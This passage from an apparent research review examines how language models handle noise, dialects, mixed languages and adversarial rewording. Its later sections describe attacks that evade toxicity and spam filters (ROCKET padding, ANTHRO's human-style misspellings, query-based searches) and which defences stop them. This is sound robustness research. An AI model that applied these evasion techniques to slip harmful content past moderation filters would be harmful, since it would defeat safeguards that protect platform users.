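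Large language models can also learn to cope with random noise. Tao and colleagues continued training a group of them on noisy text and compared their predictions for clean and corrupted versions of a sentence. With 10% of characters replaced, the average distance between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.30 to 0.17, where 0 means identical. Training on noisy examples also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on noisy film reviews by up to 19% without lowering its accuracy on clean ones. The largest gain came at a noise rate of 30%, which leaves only about one five-letter word in six intact. Few people make that many errors when they type, and the study did not include errors that people had made.

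How much performance on ordinary text drops therefore depends on the method. The drop was severe when the training text never contained the correct spellings, moderate for most of the retrained encoders, and close to zero for Karpukhin and colleagues' translation systems and for the language models that Tao and colleagues tested on tasks. Keeping plenty of clean text in the training data seems to be part of the reason some drops were so small.

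### Do methods that help on new kinds of text also help under attack?

The reverse question is whether a method that helps a model with unfamiliar text also protects it from attacks. In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared four methods against ordinary training. For sentence pairs, they trained RoBERTa on SNLI, whose premises are image captions, and tested it on ten sets of pairs built to probe particular skills.

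| Training | SNLI accuracy | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.6% | 61.7% |
| A second dataset added | 87.8% | 63.3% |
| Randomly altered copies added | 87.2% | 63.1% |
| Adjustment for known shortcuts | 81.8% | 63.4% |
| Only the hardest 10% of SNLI kept | 62.6% | 65.8% |

The last method discards examples that a simple classifier finds easy, since those are the most likely to contain shortcuts. It had the best average on the other tests, but it was the only method that made the model easier to fool. Accuracy fell on every kind of altered sentence that Gokhale and colleagues tried, including misspellings and synonym swaps. The other three methods improved both the average on the other tests and the results under attack.

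The average gain from discarding easy examples came entirely from three of the ten tests, which use templates to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The judge near the lawyer smiled" does not entail "The lawyer smiled", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. On the other seven tests combined, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also reduced accuracy on unfamiliar text in question answering.

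Doing better on one kind of new text therefore doesn't guarantee doing better under attack. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also found, across the wider literature, that methods designed for one kind of unfamiliar text sometimes improve performance on another kind and sometimes reduce it.

A stronger test would measure how often an attack fools each of many models, then check whether the models fooled more often also make more errors on text that people have changed. Gokhale and colleagues compared five ways of training rather than many different models, and their other tests contain little everyday writing. Wu and colleagues covered 42 models and real edits but did not measure how easily attacks fooled them. Ganesh and colleagues found uneven losses, and even accuracy on clean text was a poor guide to how models handled typos,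 which is a reason not to assume the answer.

### Which kinds of carry-over have support

The strongest evidence of carry-over comes from translation systems that read characters, where training on random spelling errors helps with real misspellings. The random errors must include missing letters, and the benefit is small when misspellings are rare. Training question-answering encoders on random changes to letters and words also seems to help them handle editors' revisions, though the gain is less certain than it looks because the test sets were selected. For large language models, the training experiments show only that training on random noise makes them more robust to that kind of noise.

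These experiments all trained models on random or rule-based changes, and none tested whether training on the output of a search such as TextFooler's helps with mistakes people make. The closest result comes from a small hate speech experiment by Gabriel and colleagues, in which training on TextFooler's examples barely improved the classifier on a separate test.

Robustness therefore carries over when the artificial changes resemble the real ones, as missing letters do, but Karpukhin and colleagues' results on Reddit show how quickly the benefit disappears when they don't. A writer who shortens "catholique" to "catho" has not made a mistake, and a model can handle the short form only if it has learned how such writers use the language.

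## How do models handle dialects and different ways of phrasing a request?

A French speaker who writes "catho" is using a short form that other French speakers recognise. Dialects have many shared forms like this, in grammar as well as vocabulary. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three customers chasing a late parcel. The Indian English speaker asks the company to "kindly do the needful and prepone the delivery", meaning to bring it forward. The customer from northern England writes, "Me parcel's not arrived; summat were up wi' the courier." The Australian hopes for it "this arvo", or this afternoon.

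### What varies, and by what rules

In each row below, the two versions mean the same thing.

| What varies | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Verb forms | She always studying | She is always studying |
| Negation | He don't take no breaks | He doesn't take any breaks |
| Word order | What tips ye have? | What tips do you have? |
| Vocabulary | hot press | linen closet |
| Spelling | organise | organize |
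| Language | We didn't know where les gens allaient | We didn't know where the people were going |
| Directness | Dana never got that invoice | Send Dana the invoice |

*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) divides written dialect into vocabulary, spelling and grammar. Its Irish examples include "ye" and "hot press". Mixing languages and hinting also change the wording of a request without changing what the person wants, though they are not dialects.

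Dialects have their own grammatical rules. About 33 million people speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They can drop "is" from "She is studying" but not from the end of "I know where she is". Standard English allows contractions in the same places, so "she's studying" is fine but "I know where she's" is not. In AAVE, "She be studying" means that she studies regularly, while "She studying" usually means that she is doing it now. A program that treated "is", "be" and a blank as synonyms would produce some ungrammatical sentences and change the meaning of others.

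Dialect features also occur together. Canadians usually write "colour" with a "u" and "organize" with a "z". Swapping each spelling independently would produce "color" and "organise" in the same message as often as "colour" and "organize", though few people write that way.

Features of the same dialect often appear together because the same people use them. Suppose 5% of users write in a dialect with two features that nobody else uses, and each feature appears in half of their sentences. Each feature then appears in 2.5% of all sentences. If the two were independent, they would appear together in 0.06% of all sentences. But if a quarter of these users' sentences contain both, the actual figure is 1.25%, or 20 times as many. All of those sentences come from the same 5% of users, so a model's errors on the combination would repeatedly affect the same people.

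### Reasoning problems rewritten by AAVE speakers

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) to rewrite 1,216 programming, logic, maths and planning problems from seven existing benchmarks. The writers had to keep every number, name and condition. Other AAVE speakers checked that the results sounded natural, and people who did not speak AAVE checked that no essential information had changed.

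One maths problem began "John is raising money for a school trip", which became "John been raisin' money fo' a school trip" in the new version. The table gives the share of problems that some of the models solved.

| Model | Standard English | AAVE | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2% | 86.6% | −2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | −11.6 |
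| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% | −4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | −6.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8% | 27.4% | −11.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | −0.9 |

Every model did worse on AAVE, and only Llama 3 8B's loss was too small to be statistically significant.

Most of GPT-4o's 11.6-point loss comes from the planning problems, which ask for the shortest time in which someone could finish a set of steps. Its score on these problems fell from 78.3% to 31.2%, and because they make up a fifth of the benchmark, this accounts for about 9 of the points lost. In the other three categories, it lost between 0.3 and 5 points. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score on the AAVE planning problems to 66.2%, so it could understand many of the problems it had failed. The dialect may have affected how carefully it worked through them.

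Some of the other failures were misreadings. One programming prompt included "you gon' write a python function, python_function", and GPT-4o took this as a general statement instead of an instruction to use that name. A test that calls the function by name would then fail even if the code worked.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether models did worse on AAVE prompts just because the text was unfamiliar. They measured the prompts' perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is under a language model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the Standard English prompts averaged 9.4 and the AAVE prompts 17.5. They then added random errors to the Standard English prompts until their perplexity matched that of the AAVE prompts. The larger models they tested still did worse on the AAVE prompts than on the Standard English prompts with errors.

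Adding AAVE grammar by rule also hurt four of the five models in that test less than the human rewrites did. One reason is that the rules leave out ordinary phrases. For example, the AAVE writers often replaced the instruction to "encode" an answer with "wrap it up". No standard list of AAVE features includes "up", yet it was among the words that best distinguished the two sets of prompts. Lin and colleagues found that a count of such words predicted GPT-4o's losses somewhat better than a count of textbook AAVE features did (correlations of −0.32 and −0.26).

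### Exam questions rewritten by rule

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a program to apply the grammar rules of six English dialects to three sets of questions: BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, a set of science questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The program left the answers and any supporting passages in Standard English.

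Pan and colleagues report accuracy on all the altered questions and, separately, on only those the model had answered correctly in Standard English. The two figures can be very different, as they are for Singaporean English.

| Model | Test | Standard English | Singaporean English | Change in points | Loss among questions it first got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | BoolQ | 71.3% | 66.5% | −4.8 | 16.7% |
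| Gemma 2B | MMLU | 34.1% | 34.1% | 0.0 | 21.6% |
| Mistral 7B | BoolQ | 85.4% | 79.8% | −5.6 | 11.8% |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 61.3% | 58.5% | −2.8 | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | BoolQ | 87.7% | 84.6% | −3.1 | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | MMLU | 71.5% | 68.7% | −2.8 | 11.2% |

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 20%, comes from the last column, which counts only the questions that a model first got right. Gemma 2B shows that loss on MMLU even though its overall accuracy does not change. Counting only those questions exaggerates the harm, as it did with the Wikipedia edits, and especially here because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. The change in overall accuracy is the better estimate of the harm to a user who writes in dialect, and here it ranges from zero to a loss of about six points.

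Pan and colleagues also applied the rules one at a time. Three of them caused much of the drop in performance: using "it" for "there" (as in "It's a bank on the corner"), leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun ("She a doctor"), and using "y'all" for "you". On the questions where one of these rules applied, it alone produced at least 45% of the dialect's full drop. For the African American, Appalachian and Southern varieties, the share was 64% to 85%. Dropping "the" rarely lowered performance.

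This analysis has the same selection problem. If the ranking of the rules holds up, though, developers could reduce much of the loss by training on a few constructions that several dialects share.

### Six groups of Vietnamese dialects

Standard written Vietnamese is close to the northern dialects, so speakers from other regions depart from it to different degrees. In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) had people from six regions rewrite each of 400 Standard Vietnamese items, giving 2,400 dialect versions. The items cover emotion recognition, sentence pairs, questions about a passage and multiple-choice reading questions. The writers changed only the text a user might type, such as the question, and left the passage in Standard Vietnamese.

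Across ten models, the dialect versions lowered the average score by 2.8 points. The perplexity column shows how much less probable the dialect text was than the standard text under a small reference model. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Dialect group | Perplexity ratio | Average change, all tasks | Average change, questions about a passage | GPT-4o, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.93 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
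| Southern | 1.49 | −1.8 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| South-Central | 1.90 | −2.4 | −6.7 | −0.3 |
| North-Central I | 1.91 | −2.2 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| North-Central II | 2.73 | −4.7 | −8.3 | −1.3 |
| North-Central III | 3.33 | −6.2 | −9.8 | −1.9 |

Performance losses grow roughly in line with a dialect's distance from the standard, so the overall average is a poor guide to the loss for any one group of speakers. Performance fell most on questions about a passage, probably because the question and the passage no longer used the same words for the same things.

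Tran and colleagues favoured benchmark items containing words that vary by region, so the losses are larger than they would be on a random sample. Reviewers judged that 72.1% of the rewrites fully preserved the meaning, 21.4% partly preserved it and 6.5% did not. Changed meanings could explain some of a 2.8-point loss, but they don't easily explain why Qwen2.5 3B lost 10.4 points on the North-Central III versions when GPT-4o lost 1.9 on the same texts.

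### Email assistants that miss a hint

In the three studies above, a model only had to give an answer. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wording also affects the actions an AI agent takes. It used 400 questions about the contents of an email archive (EnronQA), 50 conversations in which an agent must call software tools (ToolTalk), and 90 office tasks involving email (WorkBench).

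A language model rewrote each request in different styles, and a rule-based program produced the dialect versions by applying every dialect feature the grammar allowed. Chen and colleagues call this "a deliberate worst case", but it produces the most heavily marked version of the dialect, whereas an attack would look for the version that most harms the model's performance. An automatic judge discarded rewrites that changed what the user wanted. Two of the researchers checked 120 of the remaining style rewrites and agreed with each other in every case on whether the rewrite kept the user's intent.

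The table gives results for the main model, GPT-5.6 Terra, as changes in percentage points from the original wording. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Wording | Email questions | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Verbose | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
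| Emotional | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singaporean English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

Chen and colleagues did not correct for the 30 comparisons in this table. One or two would look significant by chance, so the smaller effects are uncertain. The effect of indirect wording on ToolTalk is far too large to be due to chance.

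For the email questions, a system first retrieves five emails and a model then answers from them, so Chen and colleagues could see which step had failed. With a retriever that matches words, verbose requests cut accuracy by 26 points because the right email was missing from the top five 28 points more often. The extra words gave the retriever more irrelevant terms to match. A retriever that had learned which terms matter found the right email almost as often as it did without the extra words, and accuracy fell by only 3 points.

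Indirect and dialect requests caused a different kind of error, in which the model usually had the right email but still answered wrongly. With the better retriever, dialect lowered accuracy by an average of 3.0 points but lowered the share of requests for which the retriever found the right email by only 0.9 points.

The agents mostly failed by doing too little. On ToolTalk, the share of required tool calls that the agent made fell by 11 percentage points for indirect requests and 10 for formal ones, while wrong actions did not change significantly. On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the agent called no tools from 0.4% to 12.2%. Formal requests often put the verb for the requested action in a subordinate clause, as when "Send Dana the invoice" becomes "It would be appreciated if the invoice could be sent to Dana." Indirect requests often omit that verb.

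Some omissions may not be mistakes. An assistant that reads "Dana never got that invoice" might reasonably ask whether to send it, but an agent that stopped to ask would fail because WorkBench scores only whether the final state of the email system is correct. Indirect requests were also hard to write well, and only 64 of the 90 WorkBench tasks had an indirect version that passed the checks.

### Do rules exaggerate dialect or understate it?

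Oh and colleagues consulted native speakers, who found that text made from a widely used database of dialect grammar was exaggerated and often old-fashioned. One earlier system had an Irish speaker say "thou". This suggests that rule-based tests, such as the one in the email study, overstate how much dialect hurts models' performance. However, Lin and colleagues found that rewrites by people hurt performance more than rule-based ones did.

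Both can be true, because the rules overuse the grammar they cover and leave out much of the vocabulary, spelling and phrasing. A rule-based score can therefore err in either direction. Human rewrites can also be unrepresentative, because someone paid to put a problem into dialect may use more of its features than they would when typing a question to a chatbot.

### Mixing languages

Many bilingual people switch languages within a conversation or a sentence. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) tested models on such mixed-language text, using human-annotated questions in 16 language pairs, and found that performance dropped by about 11% on average. Texts that mixed the languages more densely tended to cause fewer problems, so the number of foreign words is a poor measure of difficulty.

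Model performance also depends on where a sentence switches languages. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) used programs to mix other languages into Romanian sentences in several ways. For most models, switching at random points lowered performance the most, and Gemma 3 27B's F1 fell by 18.8 points. Bilingual speakers do not switch at random, so tests that do can overstate the difficulty of real mixed text.

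Some combinations of languages barely affect a model's accuracy. *Lost in the Mix* (2025) describes a program that replaced nouns in English benchmarks with their translations. French nouns lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy by about one percentage point, while Arabic nouns lowered the accuracy of ALLaM 7B, one of the models that handled Arabic well, by about six.

### Attacks that use real kinds of variation

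Most of the attacks described so far swap words or letters with little regard for how people's language varies. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) introduces Morpheus, an attack that changes only word endings and verb forms. These vary between dialects, and many people who learn English as a second language find them difficult. For each noun, verb and adjective in a text, Morpheus tries the word's other forms, such as "return", "returns" and "returned", and keeps the one that most increases the model's loss.

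Morpheus changed the question "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" The model answered "2018" to the original question but gave no answer to the changed version.

Tan and colleagues also changed word forms at random, which separates the effect of this kind of variation from that of the search. The first two rows give F1 on answerable questions, and the last gives BLEU.

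| Model | Original | Random forms | Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained only on answerable questions | 93.1 | 90.9 | 82.8 |
| BERT, also trained on unanswerable questions | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| Translation model, English to French | 43.2 | 30.4 | 20.6 |

Randomly chosen word forms reduced the translation model's performance more than half as much as the attack did, so the model was weak on unusual word forms in general. For the two question-answering models, random forms had less than a third of the attack's effect.

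Crowd workers judged that about 95% of the altered texts could have been written by a person. Native speakers of American English judged 14% of the questions and 9% of the translation sentences not to be human, and attributed most of the rest to a learner or a second-language speaker. But the altered texts can be plausible without being typical of real speakers. Morpheus combines the forms in "schedule to returned" because the combination fools the model, and no dialect or first language produces that pattern. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Morpheus finds errors that are adversarial for the model, not the errors that real learners make.

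*Code-Mixing on Sesame Street* (Tan and Joty, 2021) attacks models with sentences that mix languages. The stronger of its attacks translates a sentence into several languages, matches phrases in the translations with phrases in the original, and searches for the most damaging mixture. On sentence pairs like those in SNLI, this attack reduced the accuracy of XLM-R, a model trained on about 100 languages, from 79.9% to 8.2%, while mixing phrases at random reduced it only to 75.0%.

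Much of the attack's power comes from mixtures that hardly anyone would write. One successful example puts Russian, Swahili and Chinese into the same pair of English sentences. The full attack cut the accuracy of a smaller version of XLM-R from 74.1% on ordinary text to 3.5%, while an attack limited to English and Swahili cut it to 38.5%. In one respect, though, the attack was easier for models than real text, because it normally kept Hindi in its own script, and people who mix Hindi and English often write both in Roman letters. Writing the Hindi in Roman letters lowered the larger model's accuracy under an English–Hindi attack from 61.4% to 42.0%.

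Tan and Joty suggest that accuracy under such an attack is a lower bound on accuracy for real mixed text. This is true only if the mixtures the attack can choose from include the ones people write, and the search finds the worst of them. Even then, a lower bound of 8% is of little use when accuracy on randomly mixed text is 75%.

A person can produce the same verb form or French phrase as an attack's search, just as either can produce the misspelling "acheive". These attacks therefore weaken the case for a sharp division between adversarial changes and linguistic variation, although the two still differ in how they combine these forms.

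Defences against these attacks on word forms can also help models handle real dialects, a benefit that has not been shown for synonym attacks. *Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) describes a tokenizer that splits "returned" into "return" and a symbol for the past tense. Models that used it were more robust to attacks on word forms and handled dialects with non-standard forms better, without training on those dialects. This is probably because the attacks and the dialects both vary the forms of words.

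Training on mixed languages had a similar effect. Tan and Joty trained the smaller XLM-R on sentences that randomly mixed languages, and its accuracy on unattacked pairs whose two sentences were in different languages rose from 66.1% to 75.5%. Training on full translations without mixing gave 72.0%, so most of the gain came from seeing more languages and the rest from the mixing. Under the full attack, the model trained on mixed sentences still scored only 12.6%.

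### Do stronger models close the gap?

Several results suggest that stronger models narrow the gap between standard and nonstandard text. On the AAVE problems, o1-preview lost 2.6 points and GPT-4o lost 11.6. GPT-4o had the highest score on Standard Vietnamese and lost about one point on average in the dialects. On the Romanian sentences, GPT-5 mini never lost more than 4.4 points. In *CodeMixBench*, Yang and Chai (2025) tested mixed-language text covering 18 languages and also suggest that larger models and more training data could help.

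Moving from Standard English to AAVE raised o1-preview's error rate from 10.8% to 13.4%, and that of GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning from 17.4% to 21.6%. o1-preview's increase was smaller in percentage points, but both models made about 24% more errors on AAVE.

The email study is the main evidence against the view that stronger models are more robust to rewording. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest original scores of the three models tested, but wording changes significantly affected it in 11 of 20 comparisons, compared with 8 for GPT-5.4 mini and 1 for Kimi K2.6. However, a model that completes more tasks has more successes to lose. With indirect wording on ToolTalk, Terra lost 43% of its original successes, GPT-5.4 mini lost 53% and Kimi lost 36%. Terra was in the middle by that measure, so the study shows that strength does not guarantee robustness, but not that stronger models are more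 fragile.

Weak models can also look stable because their scores are already too low to fall much. Llama 3 8B lost less than one point on the AAVE problems, but it solved only 2.5% of the planning problems in Standard English.

Asking a model to translate the request first solves only part of the problem. When Lin and colleagues told models to rephrase each AAVE problem in Standard English before answering, scores generally rose but stayed below those for the original Standard English problems. The models also wrote longer responses, which would cost more for users who pay by the word.

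### Does training on dialect help?

Painter and colleagues trained three open models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing from 18 varieties of English, then on ordinary instructions and responses. They tested the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and on VALUE, which uses rules to rewrite those tasks in African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Model | Test | Before | After dialect text | After instructions too |
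|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | GLUE | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| | VALUE | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GLUE | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 |
| | VALUE | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | GLUE | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| | VALUE | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 |

Only Qwen clearly improved on the AAVE version, and it lost 4.4 points on the Standard English version. Training on the dialect text alone lowered every score in the table. Qwen improved only after the instruction training, which used no dialect text. No model in the comparison had the instruction training alone, so it is unclear how much the dialect text contributed.

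Other experiments are more encouraging but test different abilities. Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* that training on dialect data made models that process speech more robust to Japanese dialects. After Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on synthetic dialogues that native speakers had helped to design, its accuracy at identifying the dialect of real texts rose from 38.9% to 58.3%. A model that can recognise Irish English might still misread an Irish user's question, but recognising the dialect could help it interpret "hot press" as an airing cupboard rather than a factory machine.

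## How do people who want to fool a classifier really write?

Unlike dialect speakers, who want a model to understand them, some people reword spam, abuse or banned advertisements until they get past an automatic filter. Adversarial attacks could be a realistic model of what these people do, so the complaint that attacks don't resemble real writing needs to be tested separately for this group.

### Four purposes with different requirements

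Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that research on text attacks mixes up four purposes.

| Purpose | Question | What matters most in the altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Can someone get past this system? | The harmful message survives, and finding the text takes few queries |
| Evaluation | How does the model cope with the range of text that users write? | It resembles what users write |
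| Explanation | What is the model relying on? | The change is small enough to show the cause |
| Data augmentation | Will training on such texts improve the model? | It reads well and has the right label |

The paper argues for the requirements on security and data augmentation. The other two follow from the purposes themselves.

Someone evading a filter needs the message to get through and readers to understand it. Chen and colleagues therefore treat small changes and good grammar as secondary goals, although they accept that spam and fake news work better when fluent. They also assume that the evader sees only whether a message was accepted, can't send hundreds of trial versions and knows nothing about language models.

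Judged this way, attacks such as TextFooler suit neither people trying to evade a filter nor developers testing their own models. They need the model's confidence, which a filter doesn't show to the people it blocks. A developer also has the model's gradients and has no reason to ignore them. The tasks are also odd choices for security research. Of eleven earlier attack papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, only three included a task such as detecting hate speech or fake news.

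Other areas of security have the same gap. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a collaboration between academics and industry that summed up its view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients" after failing to find one who did. The failed search suggests this but doesn't prove it, because a careful attacker might leave no sign of using gradients.

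### Simple rules against published attacks

Chen and colleagues wrote a program called ROCKET to imitate real evaders. It breaks up or misspells words at random and pads the text with harmless words. Its rules came from real evasive posts, practitioners' experience, earlier papers and the researchers' intuition. They ran ROCKET and five published attacks against BERT classifiers on ten datasets, and gave each program only the classifier's final label. The table gives success rates for six of the datasets, with the average number of queries in brackets.

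| Dataset | ROCKET | DeepWordBug, stronger setting | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic tweets (HSOL) | 72.4% (18.5) | 85.4% (22) | 56.8% (139) | 10.4% (78) |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 64.2% (79) | 57.6% (46) | 40.4% (451) | 12.5% (202) |
| Unverified beauty reviews (Amazon-LB) | 38.7% (219) | 12.4% (162) | 43.0% (1,625) | 9.0% (740) |
| Computer-written reviews | 97.2% (37) | 68.8% (75) | 94.6% (401) | 18.2% (360) |
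| Sensitive emails (EDENCE) | 84.5% (21) | 79.9% (27) | 90.3% (141) | 23.9% (95) |
| Spam (Enron) | 6.5% (57) | 0.0% (182) | 1.4% (2,955) | 0.1% (682) |

BERT-Attack had the highest success rate on five of the ten datasets, ROCKET on four and DeepWordBug on one. ROCKET's advantage over BERT-Attack is speed, since BERT-Attack needed about seven times as many queries on both Amazon-LB and EDENCE. No attack did well against the spam classifiers.

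Success rates alone make the published attacks look more useful than they are, because an altered text can fool a classifier and still lose its message. Three annotators rated whether the altered texts still carried the harmful message, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (fully). On toxic text, ROCKET averaged 1.98, DeepWordBug 1.03 and BERT-Attack 0.35. BERT-Attack also averaged only 0.45 on the fake and unverified reviews, so many of its successes there would have been useless to a real evader. The annotators did not rate the sensitive emails. In one crude complaint about a toaster, PWWS changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and "place" to "topographic". A version in the style of real evaders was still clear after a swear word was broken up and a few friendly words were added.

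The toxic tweets that ROCKET altered average 14 words in their original form, but the altered versions differed from the originals by an average of 1,083 characters, nearly all of it padding. A standard tweet holds 280 characters, so nobody could have posted these texts as standard tweets. ROCKET also adds its padding before it changes any words, so the padding alone may account for much of its 72.4% result.

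The experiment's evidence about defences is more convincing. Chen and colleagues tested a defence that replaces unusually rare words with likelier ones. On the toxic tweets, it repaired 85% of TextFooler's successful examples but only 13% of ROCKET's and 1% of those from the stronger DeepWordBug. Designers could therefore make a filter much safer against synonym attacks while hardly affecting the people who actually try to get past it.

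### 600,000 alterations from real comments

ROCKET uses rules to imitate people trying to evade classifiers. For *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead collected altered spellings that people had written. They searched more than 18 million texts chosen as likely to contain offensive language, including tweets, Reddit posts, news comments and search queries.

Le and colleagues group words by sound, using an extended version of Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps the first letter of a word, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The extended version also treats look-alike symbols as letters and keeps more than one opening character. Two spellings count as versions of the same word if they have the same code and differ by few enough edits, as "republican" and "republikan" do. The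 method produced more than 600,000 alterations.

The method does not show why someone chose a spelling, so the collection mixes attempts to avoid a filter with jokes, emphasis ("dirrrty") and ordinary typing errors. The method also misses code words, which need not sound like the words they replace.

Earlier attacks altered words in ways that people seldom do. Le and colleagues generated every alteration that each earlier attack program could make to about 3,000 offensive words, then searched for the results in 34 million news comments. They found only 7.1% of TextBugger's alterations and 0.27% of DeepWordBug's, compared with 55.7% of the alterations in their own collection.

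They then built an attack, ANTHRO, that ranks words by importance as TextBugger does but takes its replacements from the collection. Against classifiers of toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, it succeeded on 71% to 82% of texts for BERT and 78% to 93% for RoBERTa. The paper's headline figures, about 83% and 91%, are for a combined attack that could also use TextBugger's misspellings, and it reached them even though software cleaned up the text before it got to the classifiers.

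When nothing cleaned up the text, TextBugger did better against BERT than ANTHRO, which uses people's own spellings. After spelling correction and the other clean-up steps, ANTHRO succeeded on an average of 73.7% of texts across both models and TextBugger on 66.3%, probably because correction software is designed to fix the kinds of slip that TextBugger makes.

ANTHRO's texts also looked more human. Le and colleagues showed people pairs of altered texts, one from each attack, and asked which a person was more likely to have written. Participants found "stuupid" more believable than "sutpid", for example. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means always choosing ANTHRO's text, crowd workers averaged 0.71 and professional annotators 0.70. For preserving meaning, the scores were 0.82 and 0.75. The comparison doesn't show that participants would have mistaken ANTHRO's texts for unaltered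 writing.

The most useful result for judging attacks comes from Perspective API, a toxicity detector that many publishers use, made by Google's sister company Jigsaw. On 200 toxic texts, its score was 0.95 before any changes. The paper calls this precision, but it is probably the share of texts the detector caught, since all of them were toxic. Replacing words at random with human alterations lowered the score to 0.90 when a quarter of the words changed and 0.82 when half did. When the combined attack chose the changes, the score fell to 0.12. Realistic spellings don't make an attack's success rate realistic, because most of the drop came from the attack's search for effective changes, which relied on confidence scores that people posting comments don't normally see.

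Le and colleagues made a BERT classifier harder to fool by training it on human-altered spellings from a separate set of news comments. ANTHRO's success rate fell from 72% to 41% on toxic comments, from 82% to 30% on hate speech and from 71% to 35% on cyberbullying. In the test with random replacements, the trained classifier's score stayed fairly steady and was 3% to 14% higher than Perspective API's. The combined attack still succeeded on 72% of toxic comments. In *NoisyHate*, Ye and Le (2023) later built a test set from alterations on social platforms and found that these still fooled BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective API.

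### Learning to imitate human attackers

New human-written attacks are expensive to collect, so a developer may want to generate more from a small set. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained a text generator on human-written attacks and had it produce more in the same style. They then tested whether training a classifier on these imitations prepared it for attacks that people wrote later.

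The main test used ANLI, a set of sentence pairs in which crowd workers wrote hypotheses to fool a model. They wrote them in three rounds, against stronger models each time. Sinha and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on the first round plus generated examples, then measured its accuracy on the other two rounds.

| Added to the first round of human attacks | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.5% | 29.4% |
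| TextFooler's versions of them | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack's versions of them | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitations | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Imitations steered towards the right label | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Adding imitations to the training data raised accuracy by about 7 to 11 percentage points. Adding TextFooler and BERT-Attack examples lowered accuracy on round 2 and raised it by at most two points on round 3. In this direct test, training on such attacks did not prepare the model for human opponents. The gains from imitation started from a very low base, however. Before the imitations were added, the classifier did no better than guessing, which would score about 33% on this three-label task.

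The results on hate speech are weaker. On the last round of human attacks, steered imitation raised the score from 0.77 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The standard error was 0.018, so chance could explain the difference.

Neither an attack's success rate nor the accuracy of its labels predicted its value for training. TextFooler's valid examples fooled the original classifier 96% of the time and the direct imitations fooled it 76% of the time, yet only the imitations helped. When Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each method, 51% of TextFooler's had the right label, compared with 39% of the direct imitations. They could not explain this.

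The method needs a fair number of human examples. With 500, the classifier did worse on round 2 than it had without imitations, but with about 1,000 it improved on both later rounds. The later attacks came from a fixed collection, so nobody was trying to fool the retrained classifier. People who could see its decisions might soon find new weaknesses. The attackers were also crowd workers in a research task, and their methods may differ from those of people evading a filter.

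### Evidence from filters in use

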